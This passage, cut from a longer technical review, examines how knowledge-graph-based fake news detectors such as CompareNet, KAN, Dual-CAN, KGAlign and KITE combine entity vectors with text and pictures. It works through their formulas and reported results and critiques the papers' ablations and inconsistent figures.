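Max pooling combines the comparison vectors of all the entities in the article. If the article has one other entity, with the vector (0, 2), the result is (1, 2). CompareNet also max-pools the sentence vectors into a document vector, joins the two pooled vectors end to end, and passes them to a final softmax layer.

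Suppose there are two classes, and the document vector alone makes the score for "fake" 0.4 higher than the score for "trusted". If the final layer gives the comparison's two values, 1 and 2, weights of −0.5 and 0.6, the comparison adds −0.5 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 0.7 to this difference. The difference becomes 1.1, and the probability that the article is fake rises from 60% to 75%.

### What the comparison can measure

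The training loss depends only on the article's label. It has no term that pulls x towards y in trusted articles or pushes them apart in fake ones, so the match that Hu and colleagues assume would have to develop without being directly trained for. They do not report measuring this match.

The difference also contributes less than it seems to, because W_a is linear. If x represents the article and y represents Wikipedia, then W_a(x − y) = W_a x − W_a y, which a layer that received x and y joined end to end could also compute.

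The difference is also a poor measure of distance because it has a sign. If y is 2 in some position, an x of 3 gives a difference of 1, and an x of 1 gives −1. Both values of x are equally far from y, but in an article with one entity, any weight that makes a difference of 1 count towards "fake" makes a difference of −1 count towards "trusted".

The two vectors interact only in the product, which is positive where their numbers have the same sign and negative where the signs differ. Adding up the products gives the dot product, a common measure of similarity. If CompareNet does detect a poor match, it probably does so through these products.

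Max pooling tends to produce larger values for articles with more entities, because the largest of thirty numbers tends to be larger than the largest of three. The classifier could use these values as a rough count of entities, whether or not any entity conflicts with Wikipedia.

### Results on SLN and LUN

Hu and colleagues used the same two tests as Vaibhav and colleagues, and report averages over five runs. The table shows micro F1.

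| Model | SLN, two classes | LUN-test, four classes |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 81.11 | 55.06 |
| BERT | 84.16 | 64.66 |
| GCN | 85.83 | 65.00 |
| GCN + attention | 85.27 | 67.08 |
| GAT | 86.39 | 65.50 |
| GAT, two heads | 84.72 | 66.95 |
| CompareNet | 89.17 | 69.05 |

On SLN, CompareNet beats the best baseline in the table by 2.8 points, or ten of the 360 articles. However, Vaibhav and colleagues had already reported a recall of 88.9 for the GAT with two heads. Because SLN has equal numbers of trusted and satirical articles, this recall equals the GAT's accuracy, which means it labeled 320 articles correctly, one fewer than CompareNet's 321.

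The lower figure of 84.72 for the same model seems to come from the second run in the 2019 paper's code repository, whose results also match the scores for the LSTM and the other sentence-graph models. That run used articles from the training outlets to choose between versions of a model, while CompareNet and the run that reached 88.9 used LUN-test. Choosing a version that does well on unfamiliar outlets should help on SLN, so it is fairer to compare CompareNet with the 88.9 run, and those two scores differ by a single article.

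A later detector, EDU4FD, reached the same level on SLN without a knowledge base. *Detecting fake news by enhanced text representation with multi-EDU-structure awareness* (2022) describes how it splits an article into clauses and connects them by rhetorical relations such as cause and condition. Trained on the same satirical and trusted articles from LUN, it was 89.39% accurate on SLN. The paper also lists a score of 85.8% for the GAT with two heads, so published results for that model range from 84.7% to 88.9%.

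The result on LUN-test is better evidence for CompareNet. CompareNet leads there by two points, or about 59 of 3,000 articles, but some of that lead comes from the topics rather than from Wikipedia.

### Removing one part at a time

Hu and colleagues measured the contribution of each part on LUN-test.

| Version of CompareNet | Micro F1 | Macro F1 | Loss in micro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 69.05 | 68.26 | |
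| Without triples | 68.74 | 68.17 | 0.31 |
| Without entity comparison | 67.46 | 66.35 | 1.59 |
| Without topics | 67.40 | 66.73 | 1.65 |
| Without topics or entity comparison | 65.00 | 63.79 | 4.05 |
| Two-way edges between sentences and entities | 66.35 | 65.74 | 2.70 |
| Vectors joined instead of compared | 67.40 | 66.25 | 1.65 |

Without the triples, CompareNet misclassifies about nine more articles out of 3,000. It still has the opening paragraphs from Wikipedia, and it keeps 1.28 of the 1.59 points that knowledge adds, or about four fifths. Most of the benefit therefore comes from text about the entities rather than from the graph of facts. In their survey, Gong and colleagues describe CompareNet's external vector as an encoding of the Wikipedia paragraph and do not mention triples. However, Hu and colleagues did not test triples without the Wikipedia paragraphs, and triples might help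 more if they were the only source.

**Entity comparison.** Since no edges lead from entities back to sentences, removing the comparison removes all the knowledge from Wikipedia. The loss is about 48 articles. (Hu and colleagues put it at about 1.3 points, which seems to be the loss relative to the version without triples.)

Removing the topics from CompareNet lowers its performance slightly more than removing the knowledge does. LDA derives the topics from the dataset's own sentences, so grouping those sentences by subject contributes about as much to performance as using an outside encyclopaedia.

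For the version without topics and entity comparison, Hu and colleagues report the same four scores as for the GCN baseline, so it is presumably the same model. CompareNet without topics and entities would still have attention weights between sentences, so the GAT, at 65.50, is a closer equivalent. The four-point loss therefore includes the effect of switching to a different graph network.

The version with two-way edges has both topics and Wikipedia but does worse than the versions that lack one of them, so the direction of these edges matters more than the presence of the triples. Hu and colleagues conclude that accurate knowledge caused the classifier to make errors once it entered the sentence vectors. The Wikipedia vectors may instead have helped the network recognise particular names from the training outlets, which would be less useful on new outlets.

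Joining the vectors instead of comparing them gives a score of 67.40, almost the same as the 67.46 obtained by leaving out the knowledge. On this dataset, information about the entities helped only when the network compared it with the article. The product of the vectors is the most likely source of the gain, because their difference adds nothing that joining could not provide, but Hu and colleagues did not test the product and the difference separately.

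### Is a mismatch a contradiction?

Besides the mammogram article, Hu and colleagues discuss another article from LUN-test that CompareNet labelled correctly only with the comparison step. It warns that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could threaten the natural health community and target almost any company it wanted by misusing something that the published extract does not identify. According to Wikipedia, the FDA is responsible for protecting public health by supervising food, tobacco products and dietary supplements.

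Hu and colleagues consider the article and the entry contradictory. But the entry describes the FDA's duties, and an agency with a duty to protect the public can still abuse its powers. An accurate report of FDA misconduct would differ from the entry in the same way.

The labels do not show whether either article is false, because both probably come from The Natural News, and LUN labels all of that outlet's articles as propaganda.

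A contradiction is a relation between two statements, and vectors that summarise whole passages may not preserve it. "Mammography detects breast cancer early" and "Mammography does not detect breast cancer early" contradict each other but share almost all their words, so their vectors may be close together. "The hospital bought a mammography machine for $300,000" contradicts nothing in the Wikipedia entry, but its words about money and purchasing could put its vector further from the entry's than those of the other two sentences.

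The formula could in principle represent a contradiction. Suppose one position in both vectors held 1 for "this procedure works" and −1 for "it does not". The product at that position would be −1 whenever the article and Wikipedia disagreed, whichever made the positive claim. But the network starts from random word vectors and would have to learn this encoding from labels assigned by outlet, which do not particularly favour it. The network can more easily learn that unreliable outlets discuss the FDA in language unlike an encyclopaedia's.

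A linking error can also look like a contradiction. If TAGME links a name to the wrong page, the article and the description are about different things, so their vectors will probably match badly even if the article is true. Hu and colleagues mention that wrong links caused some of CompareNet's failures but do not say how many.

One test of the comparison would be to reverse a claim in an article and check whether the vector changes. Another would be to give each entity a different entity's description. If accuracy stayed the same after this swap, CompareNet could not be using the information in the descriptions about specific entities. Hu and colleagues report neither experiment.

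### A rerun on another dataset

*FineFake* (2024) tests CompareNet on the new FineFake dataset, which contains 16,909 items from social media, official news outlets and the fact-checking website Snopes. The dataset includes Wikidata triples and descriptions for the entities, and human annotators checked the automatic entity links that were less certain.

Adding this knowledge raised CompareNet's accuracy from 78.0% to 79.1%, or about 37 more correct predictions on some 3,400 test items. The gain is similar to the one on LUN-test, but the experiment used only one random seed, so it does not show how much the scores vary between runs.

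The accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the labels depend heavily on the platform. In FineFake, 95% of the items from official outlets are real, compared with 78% from social media and 33% from Snopes. Choosing the most common label for each platform would be correct for 77.6% of the items. The platform can also be partly inferred from the length of the text, since items from official outlets average 813 words and those from the others average fewer than 20.

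FineFake's own detector, KEAN, averages the TransE vectors of the article's entities and their Wikidata neighbours, then joins the average to the text and image vectors without comparing them. Adding knowledge raised its accuracy from 79.0% to 80.3%, a slightly larger gain than CompareNet's. On LUN-test, by contrast, joining did not help. The results may differ because FineFake's training and test items come from the same platforms, so a classifier can benefit from learning which names go with which label.

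FineFake also labels why an item is fake, and one category covers items that contradict external knowledge. CompareNet should be good at finding these. With all six labels, CompareNet's accuracy was 65.6%, while labelling every item "real" would score about 62%.

### Comparing sentences with descriptions

Dual-CAN, a later detector introduced in *Entity-Aware Dual Co-Attention Network for Fake News Detection* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), uses CompareNet's idea without the triples or the graph. It compares an article's sentences directly with the sentences in its entities' Wikipedia descriptions.

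Dual-CAN computes a score for every pair of an article sentence s and a description sentence d:

F = tanh( dᵀ W s )

W is a learned matrix, and tanh keeps the score between −1 and 1. The scores help determine how much weight each sentence gets. The network then takes a weighted average of the article's sentences and another of the description's sentences, and passes both to the final layers. It therefore uses the comparison to weight sentences, whereas CompareNet passes the result of its comparison directly to the classifier.

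Dual-CAN does the same with readers' comments. On GossipCop, adding the descriptions to a version with the article and comments raised F1 from 91.2 to 94.7. On CoAID, F1 fell slightly, from 88.7 to 88.4, which Yang and colleagues attribute to CoAID's posts being short and naming few entities. They did not test the article alone, so it is unknown how much the descriptions help without comments.

The model gave fairly high attention weights to the first sentence of the descriptions, which usually defines the entity. This suggests that it uses basic facts about who or what the entity is. False celebrity stories rarely contradict such facts, for example that someone is an American actress, so the gain on GossipCop probably comes more from background information or from recognising types of people than from catching errors.

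Another successor, MHN, keeps CompareNet's graph and entity comparison and adds a comparison of sentiment. According to the review *Emotion Detection for Misinformation* (2023), a pretrained language model gives each sentence a sentiment vector, and a graph network updates it using the surrounding sentences. MHN compares the vectors from before and after the update. A large difference means that a sentence's tone departs from its surroundings, so the same kind of comparison can measure unusual context without a knowledge base.

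### Comparing entities with each other

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Inconsistent Matters*, look for unusual combinations of entities. Their example is a Twitter post about a shark in a subway. An article vector for "shark" might match Wikipedia's description of sharks well enough, but sharks and subways rarely appear together.

Their detector, KDCN, links entities in the text to Freebase, an older knowledge graph, and adds objects that an image-recognition program finds in the picture. It measures the distance between the TransE vectors of every pair of entities by adding up the differences in each position. The pairs furthest apart go to an attention layer, which weights them by how well they match the post's content. A second set of weights reverses the scores so that poorly matching pairs also count.

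Sun and colleagues checked their assumption before building on it. For each post, they added up the five largest distances.

| Dataset | Rumours | Other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 97.13 | 90.20 |
| Pheme | 89.13 | 82.89 |
| Weibo | 99.98 | 96.31 |

The difference is in the expected direction on all three datasets but is only 4% to 8%. It could also reflect the number of entities in each post. A post with ten entities has 45 pairs and one with four has six, so the five largest distances will usually be greater in the post with ten, even if all its entities are ordinary.

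TransE distances are an odd measure of whether two entities belong together, because the method separates related entities by a relation vector, which can be long. In the earlier example of TransE vectors, the distance from Rome to Italy is 3.5, but from Italy to France it is only 1.5. KDCN would therefore rate a post about Rome and Italy as more unusual than one about Italy and France.

KDCN still performed well in the FineFake experiments, where it was one of the two models that benefited most from added knowledge. Unlike CompareNet, it does not require a relevant Wikipedia sentence about either entity. But it measures how surprising a pairing of entities is, so it would rate a true report of a deer in a subway as just as surprising as a false one.

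### Using the facts that connect the entities

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2023) object in *KAPALM* that CompareNet treats each entity separately and ignores the relations between entities. Their model collects every entity in the article and its direct neighbours in a knowledge graph. It makes one vector from this whole graph and another from a pruned version, which keeps a neighbour only if it connects two of the article's entities. The final layer receives both vectors and one for the text, but the model doesn't compare the text with the graph.

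Removing either graph vector lowered F1 by 1.3 to 1.6 points on PolitiFact and by about 0.7 points on GossipCop. These losses are as small as those from removing CompareNet's entity comparison, even though PolitiFact articles average 55 entities each, which allows many possible connections.

Ma and colleagues' main example also shows that the comparison depends on linking each name to the right entry. The article names Dennis Bray and Hans von Storch, and Ma and colleagues consider it helpful that the graph describes Bray as a biologist and von Storch as a climatologist. This is probably the wrong Bray, since the Dennis Bray who surveys climate scientists with von Storch is a social scientist. A detector that compared the article with the biologist's entry would find a mismatch that has no bearing on whether the article is true.

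*RAEGNet* (2026) argues more broadly that most knowledge-based detectors still match entities or surface meaning and so bring in irrelevant facts. It describes two alternatives. AKA-Fake uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) to select only the relevant parts of a knowledge graph. MUSER searches for evidence in several steps, as a human fact-checker would, so it is not limited to the opening paragraph of an encyclopaedia article.

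## How are entity vectors combined with the text?

CompareNet fuses entity information with the text by comparing entity vectors, but most detectors skip this comparison. Some concatenate the entity vectors with the text vector, and others use attention to weight each entity based on the article. More recent designs give a transformer a knowledge vector alongside vectors for the text and a picture.

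### Joining an average to the text

In DEAP-FAKED, Mayank and colleagues average the ComplEx vectors of a headline's n entities. They then join the average to a vector t for the headline, which comes from a two-layer LSTM that processes the words in both directions:

ē = (1/n) Σ_i e_i

z = [ t ‖ ē ]

A feed-forward network turns z into the probability that the headline is fake. If this network had a single layer, the score would be w_t · t + w_e · ē + b, and an entity would add the same amount to it whatever the headline claimed. With a hidden layer, that amount can depend on the claim. Suppose one position of t is 1 when a headline reports a death, and one position of ē is 1 when the entity is a head of state. A hidden unit that computes ReLU(t + ē − 1) from these two positions outputs 1 only when both are 1, so the network can give the combination its own weight. If the headline also names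 a city, whose vector has a zero in that position, the average drops to 0.5 and the unit outputs 0.5.

Mayank and colleagues compared the graph vectors with Wikipedia text about the same entities. The table gives macro F1, averaged over three runs.

| Input | Kaggle titles | CoAID |
|---|---|---|
| Title only | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Title and Wikipedia descriptions | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Title and graph vectors (DEAP-FAKED) | 0.89 | 0.78 |

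On the Kaggle titles, the graph vectors raised accuracy from 0.81 to 0.90, which is about 250 more correct answers on the 2,800 test titles. Descriptions did almost as well. Mayank and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to information that the graph vectors gather from several steps away in the graph. But a better text encoder might also have closed the gap. They encoded the descriptions with SentRoBERTa, a pretrained sentence model that scored only 0.65 when they used it on the Kaggle titles alone, while a classifier based on word counts scored 0.77.

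The gain may also be partly due to a weak text model. The LSTM had a vocabulary of 10,000 words and was trained on about 11,000 titles, so it would have had no vector for many rare names. Either kind of entity vector would let the classifier identify the name in a title, even if the vector carried no useful facts. Giving each entity a fixed random vector would have tested this explanation, but Mayank and colleagues do not report that test.

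The CoAID test set is so small that the three-point gain amounts to about four headlines, and the loss from descriptions amounts to about one.

All these scores exclude items without a linkable entity, which made up about a third of the Kaggle set and most of CoAID. A detector in real use would have to label those items too, without the graph. If adding the graph didn't change accuracy on them, the gain on the full Kaggle set would be about six points instead of nine.

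### Joining many vectors at once

Koloski and colleagues also average entity vectors, but use six embedding methods: TransE, DistMult, ComplEx, RotatE, and two relatives of ComplEx, QuatE and SimplE. Each average has 512 numbers. They join the six averages to five representations of the text. Three come from pretrained language models, one compresses the frequencies of words and short character sequences, and one contains ten simple counts, such as the number of digits. The combined vector has 5,898 numbers, 3,072 of them from the graph.

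They tested this on LIAR, the COVID-19 posts and two other datasets, FNID and PAN2020. FNID contains real and fake items from PolitiFact's website. The PAN2020 task is to decide whether a Twitter user spreads fake news, given 100 of the user's tweets. The first three results columns give the accuracy of a linear classifier, in per cent. The last column gives the best model that Koloski and colleagues report for each dataset.

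| Dataset | Test items | Text only | Graph only | Both | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR | 1,267 | 23.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 | 26.8 |
| FNID | 1,054 | 75.8 | 77.8 | 76.8 | 88.8 |
| PAN2020 | 200 | 62.0 | 67.5 | 62.0 | 72.0 |
| COVID-19 posts | 2,140 | 92.9 | 83.8 | 93.7 | 95.7 |

Adding the graph to the text produced four more correct labels on LIAR, ten on FNID, 18 on the COVID-19 posts and none on PAN2020. On FNID and PAN2020, the graph alone did better than the combination. (Koloski and colleagues write that it beat the text on PAN2020, LIAR and the COVID-19 posts, but their tables show this only for PAN2020 and FNID.)

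The best models score much higher, but they also use a different classifier. On FNID, replacing the linear classifier with a deep neural network while keeping the same inputs raised accuracy from 77.0% to 88.8%. Koloski and colleagues do not report results for a neural network that uses text alone, so the table does not show how much of the 88.8% depends on the graph.

For LIAR and FNID, the best models also include graph vectors for the metadata. For a statement by Dwayne Bohac, the program looks up vectors for his name, his job as a state representative, Texas, the Republican Party and the topic of abortion. On LIAR, these vectors alone gave 22.4% accuracy, more than the vectors for entities in the statement itself. Combining them with the text gave 24.0%, or six more correct labels than the text alone.

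On PAN2020, concatenating the 3,072 graph numbers with the text features did not change the linear classifier's accuracy, precision, recall or F1, although the graph numbers alone worked better than the text features alone. A likely cause is the difference in scale between the two inputs. An input with values around 0.01 needs a weight 100 times as large as an input with values around 1 to have the same effect, and because the classifier penalises the squares of its weights, the penalty is 10,000 times as large. The text features include raw letter counts, which run into the thousands for 100 tweets. Koloski and colleagues describe a normalisation step for their neural networks but not for the linear classifier.

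The graph vectors for PAN2020 also do not mainly represent entities. The program links text to Wikidata by matching strings, and the most common matches in these tweets were web links, numbers and words such as "need", "give" and "like". Averaging the vectors for these matches is close to averaging ordinary word vectors.

Koloski and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on each of the 2,047 possible combinations of the 11 representations, using a tenth of the data for every dataset except PAN2020. On the COVID-19 posts, compressed word and character frequencies alone, with no graph vectors, had the highest F1, although nine larger combinations equalled their accuracy. On FNID, the best combination used three graph embeddings and the ten simple counts, with no language model. These rankings are unreliable because the test sets were small (the accuracies imply only 106 items for FNID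 and 127 for LIAR) and the top score among 2,047 combinations will be partly due to chance.

### Giving each source a weight

Concatenation can include an explicit weight for each source. Koloski, Pollak and colleagues (2025), in *FuDoBa*, compress each vector separately to 16, 32 or 64 numbers, and then multiply it by a weight between 0 and 1:

x = [ α_text P_text ‖ α_wiki P_wiki ‖ α_local P_local ]

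P_text comes from an OpenAI embedding model, P_wiki from RotatE vectors for Wikidata entities, and P_local from a graph that a language model extracts from the dataset's own texts. Each source has a weight, and a weight of zero removes the source. An automated search trains a classifier with each of 50 settings of the weights and lengths and keeps the best setting.

The six test datasets cover product reviews, hate speech and types of news article, but not fake news. The average weights were 0.78 for text, 0.43 for Wikidata and 0.50 for the local graph. These weights don't reliably measure importance, because the classifier can compensate for a small weight by learning a larger one of its own. On music reviews, the search gave text a weight of only 0.1, but text alone had a macro F1 of 92.9, slightly higher than the weighted combination's 92.7.

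Joining the full Wikidata vector to the text, without weights or compression, improved results on three datasets and worsened them on three others, including both news datasets. FuDoBa's weighted version scored 5.6 points higher than text alone on one news dataset, which has only 272 test articles, and was within about a point of text alone on the other five datasets.

### Letting the article choose its entities

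Averaging gives every entity the same weight, and FuDoBa uses the same weights for every document. Attention can set different weights for each article. KGF, which builds its graph from news, uses attention to weight its entity vectors. *KAN* (Dun, Tu and colleagues, 2021) also applies attention to each entity's neighbours in an external graph.

KAN uses TAGME to link the entities mentioned in an article to Wikidata and then collects every entity one edge away from each linked entity. For Barack Obama, these neighbours include "politician", the United States and the Democratic Party. The network averages the neighbours' vectors to make one context vector per entity. Separate transformer layers then process the article's words and the lists of entities and context vectors.

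Let p be the article's vector, E the matrix with one row per entity, and C the matrix with one row per context vector. KAN computes two summaries:

q = softmax( (p W_Q)(E W_K)ᵀ / √d ) E W_V

r = softmax( (p W_Q)(E W_K)ᵀ / √d ) C W_V

The product in the brackets scores how well each entity matches the article. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of dimensions in the vectors being matched, keeps the scores from growing with d. The softmax turns the scores into weights. Each summary has its own learned matrices, and KAN runs four copies of the calculation in parallel. KAN still concatenates the vectors at the end, passing [ p ‖ q ‖ r ] to the final layer.

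Dun and colleagues give the example of a fake PolitiFact story that mentions Barack Obama, West Texas and a "33rd District". The entity linker connects "33rd District" to New York's 33rd congressional district, which is probably wrong for a story about West Texas. The numbers below are invented, on the assumption that W_V leaves vectors unchanged and the two formulas learn the same weights.

| Entity | Score after dividing by √d | Weight | Entity vector | Context vector |
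|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama | 2 | 0.67 | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| West Texas | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| New York's 33rd district | 0 | 0.09 | (−1, 2) | (4, 0) |
| Weighted sum | | | (0.58, 0.42) | (0.60, 1.58) |
| Plain average | | | (0, 1) | (1.67, 1) |

In the plain average, the doubtful district's vector cancels the first number of Obama's vector, but with the attention weights most of that number remains. Attention can therefore reduce the effect of a bad link, but only if the trained matrices give such entities low scores.

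The second formula also uses E to compute the scores, so the weights for the context vectors come from the entities. Depending on the article, KAN can give more weight to Obama's neighbours than to those of West Texas, but it cannot give more weight to "politician" than to "United States", because it has already averaged Obama's neighbours.

### How much of Wikidata enters KAN

Dun and colleagues train KAN's entity vectors on each news dataset, not on triples. They use word2vec, which gives words similar vectors if they appear near similar words. The vector for Obama thus reflects how the news articles use his name. Wikidata contributes only the list of neighbours. The network does not use the names or directions of the relations, so it would treat an employer and a political opponent the same way.

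Word2vec trained this way also cannot learn vectors for neighbours that the articles never mention, and Dun and colleagues do not explain how KAN handles them. They write that they trained the vectors "on each dataset", which suggests that the training text included the test articles, without their labels.

KAN's accuracy was 85.9% on PolitiFact, 77.7% on GossipCop and 78.3% on PHEME, a collection of tweets about five breaking news events. Always answering "true" would score 54%, 55% and 69%. Dun and colleagues also tested KAN without any entities or neighbours to see how much they contribute. The table gives F1 as a percentage. The scores for the reduced model are calculated from the drops in F1 that they report.

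| Model | PolitiFact | GossipCop | PHEME |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU-2, a recurrent network for text | 70.4 | 70.8 | 69.2 |
| KCNN, a convolutional network with the same entities and neighbours | 78.0 | 74.3 | 64.9 |
| KAN without entities or neighbours | 83.2 | 75.9 | 73.3 |
| KAN | 85.4 | 77.1 | 74.6 |

Adding knowledge to KAN raises its score by 2.2, 1.2 and 1.3 points on the three datasets. On PolitiFact, 2.2 points is about 16 of the roughly 730 articles that remained after Dun and colleagues set aside a tenth for validation. KAN without knowledge still beats KCNN with it on all three datasets, so most of KAN's lead over the other models comes from its text encoder, a transformer. Dun and colleagues conclude that external knowledge improves detection considerably, because the models that use it score higher than those that use only text. On PHEME, however, KCNN does worse than GRU-2, which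 uses only text.

On GossipCop, KAN's attention formulas appear to matter more than the knowledge. Removing both formulas while keeping the entities and neighbours lowered accuracy by 6.2 points, to about 71.5%. That is worse than using no knowledge at all, which gave an F1 of about 75.9. Comparing accuracy with F1 is reasonable here because the full model's scores on the two measures differ by only half a point. Articles in this dataset have 36 linked entities on average, and most of them probably have little to do with whether the story is true. On PolitiFact, removing attention lowered accuracy by 2.2 points, the same as the drop in F1 from removing knowledge altogether.

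### Attention in both directions

In KAN, the article affects the weights of the entities, but the entities cannot affect the weights of the words. Dual-CAN allows both. It uses the matrix F from the previous section, which scores each pair of article and description sentences. If S holds the article's sentence vectors as columns and D holds those of the descriptions, the weights for the article's sentences are

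H = tanh( W_s S + W_d D F )

a = softmax( w H )

The term D F adds a mixture of the description sentences to each article sentence, in amounts that depend on their scores. The description's content can therefore increase an article sentence's weight. The weights for the description's sentences come from the same formula, with the article and description swapped.

Dual-CAN had an F1 of 89.1 on GossipCop when it was given the article and descriptions but no reader comments. Yang and colleagues gave all three to RoBERTa, a pretrained language model related to BERT, which scored 89.0. Dual-CAN did as well with less information and about a tenth as many parameters, but the networks differ in many other ways. On CoAID, adding descriptions to the article and comments lowered F1 slightly but raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 93.7 to 95.4. That measure covers every possible threshold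 for calling an item fake, so the descriptions may have improved the ranking of items without improving the final labels.

### One knowledge vector in a multimodal model

*KGAlign* (La, Nguyen and Dao, 2025) combines text, pictures and a knowledge graph. RoBERTa encodes the text. CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, encodes the whole picture, and an object detector adds vectors for up to 36 regions of it.

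The knowledge vector takes several steps.

1. The program links names in the text to a knowledge graph and collects nearby entities that connect to at least two of them. If there are too many, it keeps those with the fewest edges, because entities with many edges tend to be very general.
2. A natural language inference (NLI) model, which judges whether one text supports or contradicts another, compares each remaining triple with the news text. The program keeps a triple if either its support score or its contradiction score is high enough.
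3. An encoder turns each entity's description into a vector. La and colleagues train it on Wikidata5M in much the same way as KEPLER.
4. A graph attention network updates these vectors. An extra node with an edge to every entity in the text collects the result, and its vector T_kg represents the whole graph.

The second step comes closer to fact-checking than anything in DEAP-FAKED or KAN, because it compares the text with individual facts. But the program keeps only the higher of the two scores:

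S = max( support, contradiction )

A triple with a contradiction score of 0.9 and one with a support score of 0.9 both get S = 0.9. The program uses S to select neighbours, but La and colleagues don't describe any step that tells the graph network whether a triple supports or contradicts the text, so the classifier would have to work this out again. Under their formula, a high contradiction score would also lead the program to keep a triple, yet they write that it would reject a false triple about Hollywood staging the Moon landing because the triple contradicts a correct report.

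Cross-attention, in which one input provides the queries and the other the keys and values, then combines the three vectors:

T_fused = f_image( f_kg( T_txt, T_kg ), T_img )

The inner function adds knowledge to the text, and the outer one adds the picture. As described, each function receives one vector from each source, so attention has only one item to weight. The softmax of a single score is always 1, so the inner function gives T_kg all the weight whatever the text contains. With the usual residual connection, which adds the query back to the result, the inner function starts by computing T_txt + W T_kg, where W is a learned matrix. This is closer to concatenation than to KAN's attention. Any choice between entities must happen earlier, in the selection of neighbours and the graph network.

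La and colleagues tested parts of the model on GossipCop and on Fakeddit, a collection of posts from Reddit. As in DEAP-FAKED's experiments, they dropped items without linkable entities. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Input | Fakeddit | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 83.2 | 85.6 |
| Text and TransE vectors | 83.2 | 85.8 |
| Text and description-based entity vectors | 83.5 | 86.2 |
| The same, with randomly chosen neighbours | 83.2 | 85.4 |
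| The same, with selected neighbours | 84.1 | 86.6 |
| Text and picture | 90.7 | 87.8 |
| Text, picture and selected neighbours | 91.3 | 88.7 |

Adding knowledge with selected neighbours improved on text alone by 0.9 points on Fakeddit, or about 36 of the 3,976 test posts, and by 1.0 point on GossipCop. When a picture was already included, the gains were 0.6 and 0.9 points. The picture alone added 7.5 points on Fakeddit. Randomly chosen neighbours cancelled the benefit of the entity vectors on both datasets, which is consistent with KAN's result that badly combined knowledge can do harm. La and colleagues do not report how much the scores vary between runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be noise.

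The F1 scores from the same experiment are less reliable. On GossipCop, text with selected neighbours has a higher F1 than the full model (83.0 versus 80.5) but lower accuracy. The F1 for text alone is 70.3 in one table and 72.4 in another.

In the same study, KAN scored 82.9% on Fakeddit and 85.7% on GossipCop, within 0.3 points of text-only RoBERTa. KAN's advantage over text-only detectors disappears when the baseline is a pretrained language model.

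La and colleagues also present examples that the model classified correctly only with the graph. One, labeled real in the dataset, is a post about adoptive parents who discover that their "6-year-old" Afghan son is a 22-year-old Taliban terrorist. La and colleagues credit the graph's facts about the Taliban for the correct classification. Such facts might lead the classifier to treat the post's words as less unusual, but they cannot show whether this particular story is true.

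### Text, picture and knowledge as three tokens

*KITE* (Patel and Jha, 2026) combines an article's text, its picture and facts from Wikidata in a single transformer layer. It encodes the text with RoBERTa and the picture with CLIP. It also queries Wikidata for facts about the people, organisations and places in the article, and a two-layer graph attention network reduces these to one vector of 256 numbers. Each of the three vectors becomes a token, which is an item the transformer can attend to.

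Here the attention weights can vary, because each token attends to all three. If the text token's scores are 1 for the text itself, 1 for the picture and 0 for knowledge, knowledge gets a weight of 0.16. If the knowledge score is 2 in another article and the other scores stay the same, its weight rises to 0.58. KITE can therefore learn to rely on knowledge more in some articles than in others, though the weight on knowledge also depends on the picture's score. Three additional output layers give a confidence score for each source, which Patel and Jha offer as an explanation of the verdict.

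KITE's results provide little evidence for the design. Its accuracy on GossipCop was 88.5%, against 88.4% for XLNet, a pretrained language model that uses only text. The difference would be about two of the 1,690 articles in KITE's test set. The two scores are also not directly comparable. Patel and Jha took XLNet's score from earlier work, and the precision and recall reported with it imply that about 80% of the items in that test belonged to one class, while KITE's data is 55% real and 45% fake.

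KITE's own figures are also inconsistent with each other. With these class sizes, its precision of 92.6% and recall of 95.9% would mean an accuracy of about 94%, not the reported 88.5%.

On PolitiFact, Patel and Jha trained KITE on 260 articles and tested it on 65. They report an accuracy of 86.8% for KITE and quote 85.9% for KAN, a difference of less than one test article. Another of their tables lists KAN's accuracy as 92.0%, which would put it well ahead of KITE. This is probably a copying error, because 92.0% matches KAN's area under the ROC curve in Dun and colleagues' results.

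Patel and Jha credit the improvement to the combination of three sources, but they do not report results for KITE without the graph or with text alone on the same articles. No experiment separates the effect of the knowledge token from the effects of RoBERTa, CLIP or the choice of articles.

Papers on other recent multimodal detectors do report such tests, although these detectors retrieve outside evidence instead of adding entity vectors. In *When Local Semantics Disagree* (2026), turning off retrieval lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on Weibo, a collection of Chinese social media posts, and by 0.8 points on the related Weibo-21 dataset. In *RAEGNet*, removing the evidence lowered accuracy on Weibo-21 from 93.1% to 90.7%, while removing the picture lowered it to 85.9%. This 2.4-point loss from removing the evidence is larger than any La and colleagues found for their graph, but the datasets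 and the kinds of knowledge differ.

### What each design can learn

DEAP-FAKED averages the entity vectors. If an article about a vaccine trial also quotes a senator, the vaccine and the senator each supply half of the knowledge vector, regardless of the article's topic. The classifier can learn that a certain mixture of entities suggests fake news, and with a hidden layer it can learn that the mixture does so only alongside certain words. It cannot reliably recover the two original vectors, because many different pairs have the same average.

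KAN can learn to give the vaccine most of the weight in this article and the senator most of the weight in a report on an election. This is only useful when an article has more than one entity. With a single entity, the weight is always 1 and KAN's entity summary is that entity's vector, as in a concatenation. DEAP-FAKED works with headlines, which usually name only a few entities, while the PolitiFact articles in KAN's experiments have 55 on average. KAN's gain from knowledge was also largest on PolitiFact, although three datasets are too few to establish a pattern.

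Dual-CAN can learn to give more weight to a sentence about side effects because the vaccine's description covers the same subject. A weighted sum of entity vectors leaves the article's own representation unchanged, so it cannot adjust the weight of individual sentences in this way.

KITE can learn how knowledge and images relate, which KAN can't do because it doesn't use images. For example, KITE's transformer can respond directly to the combination of a photograph of a hospital ward and graph facts about a politician. But unlike KAN, KITE can't match individual entities with the text at the fusion step. By then, its graph network has merged entities such as the vaccine and the senator into one vector, without using the article's words to decide which is more relevant. KGAlign has the same limitation, though its NLI filter uses the text to choose which neighbours enter the graph.

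A transformer with one token for each entity would avoid this bottleneck and could weight the entities and the picture together, based on the article. But it would have to learn more from the same labels, which is a serious problem with a training set as small as KITE's 260 articles.

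## What does a knowledge graph add to a language model?

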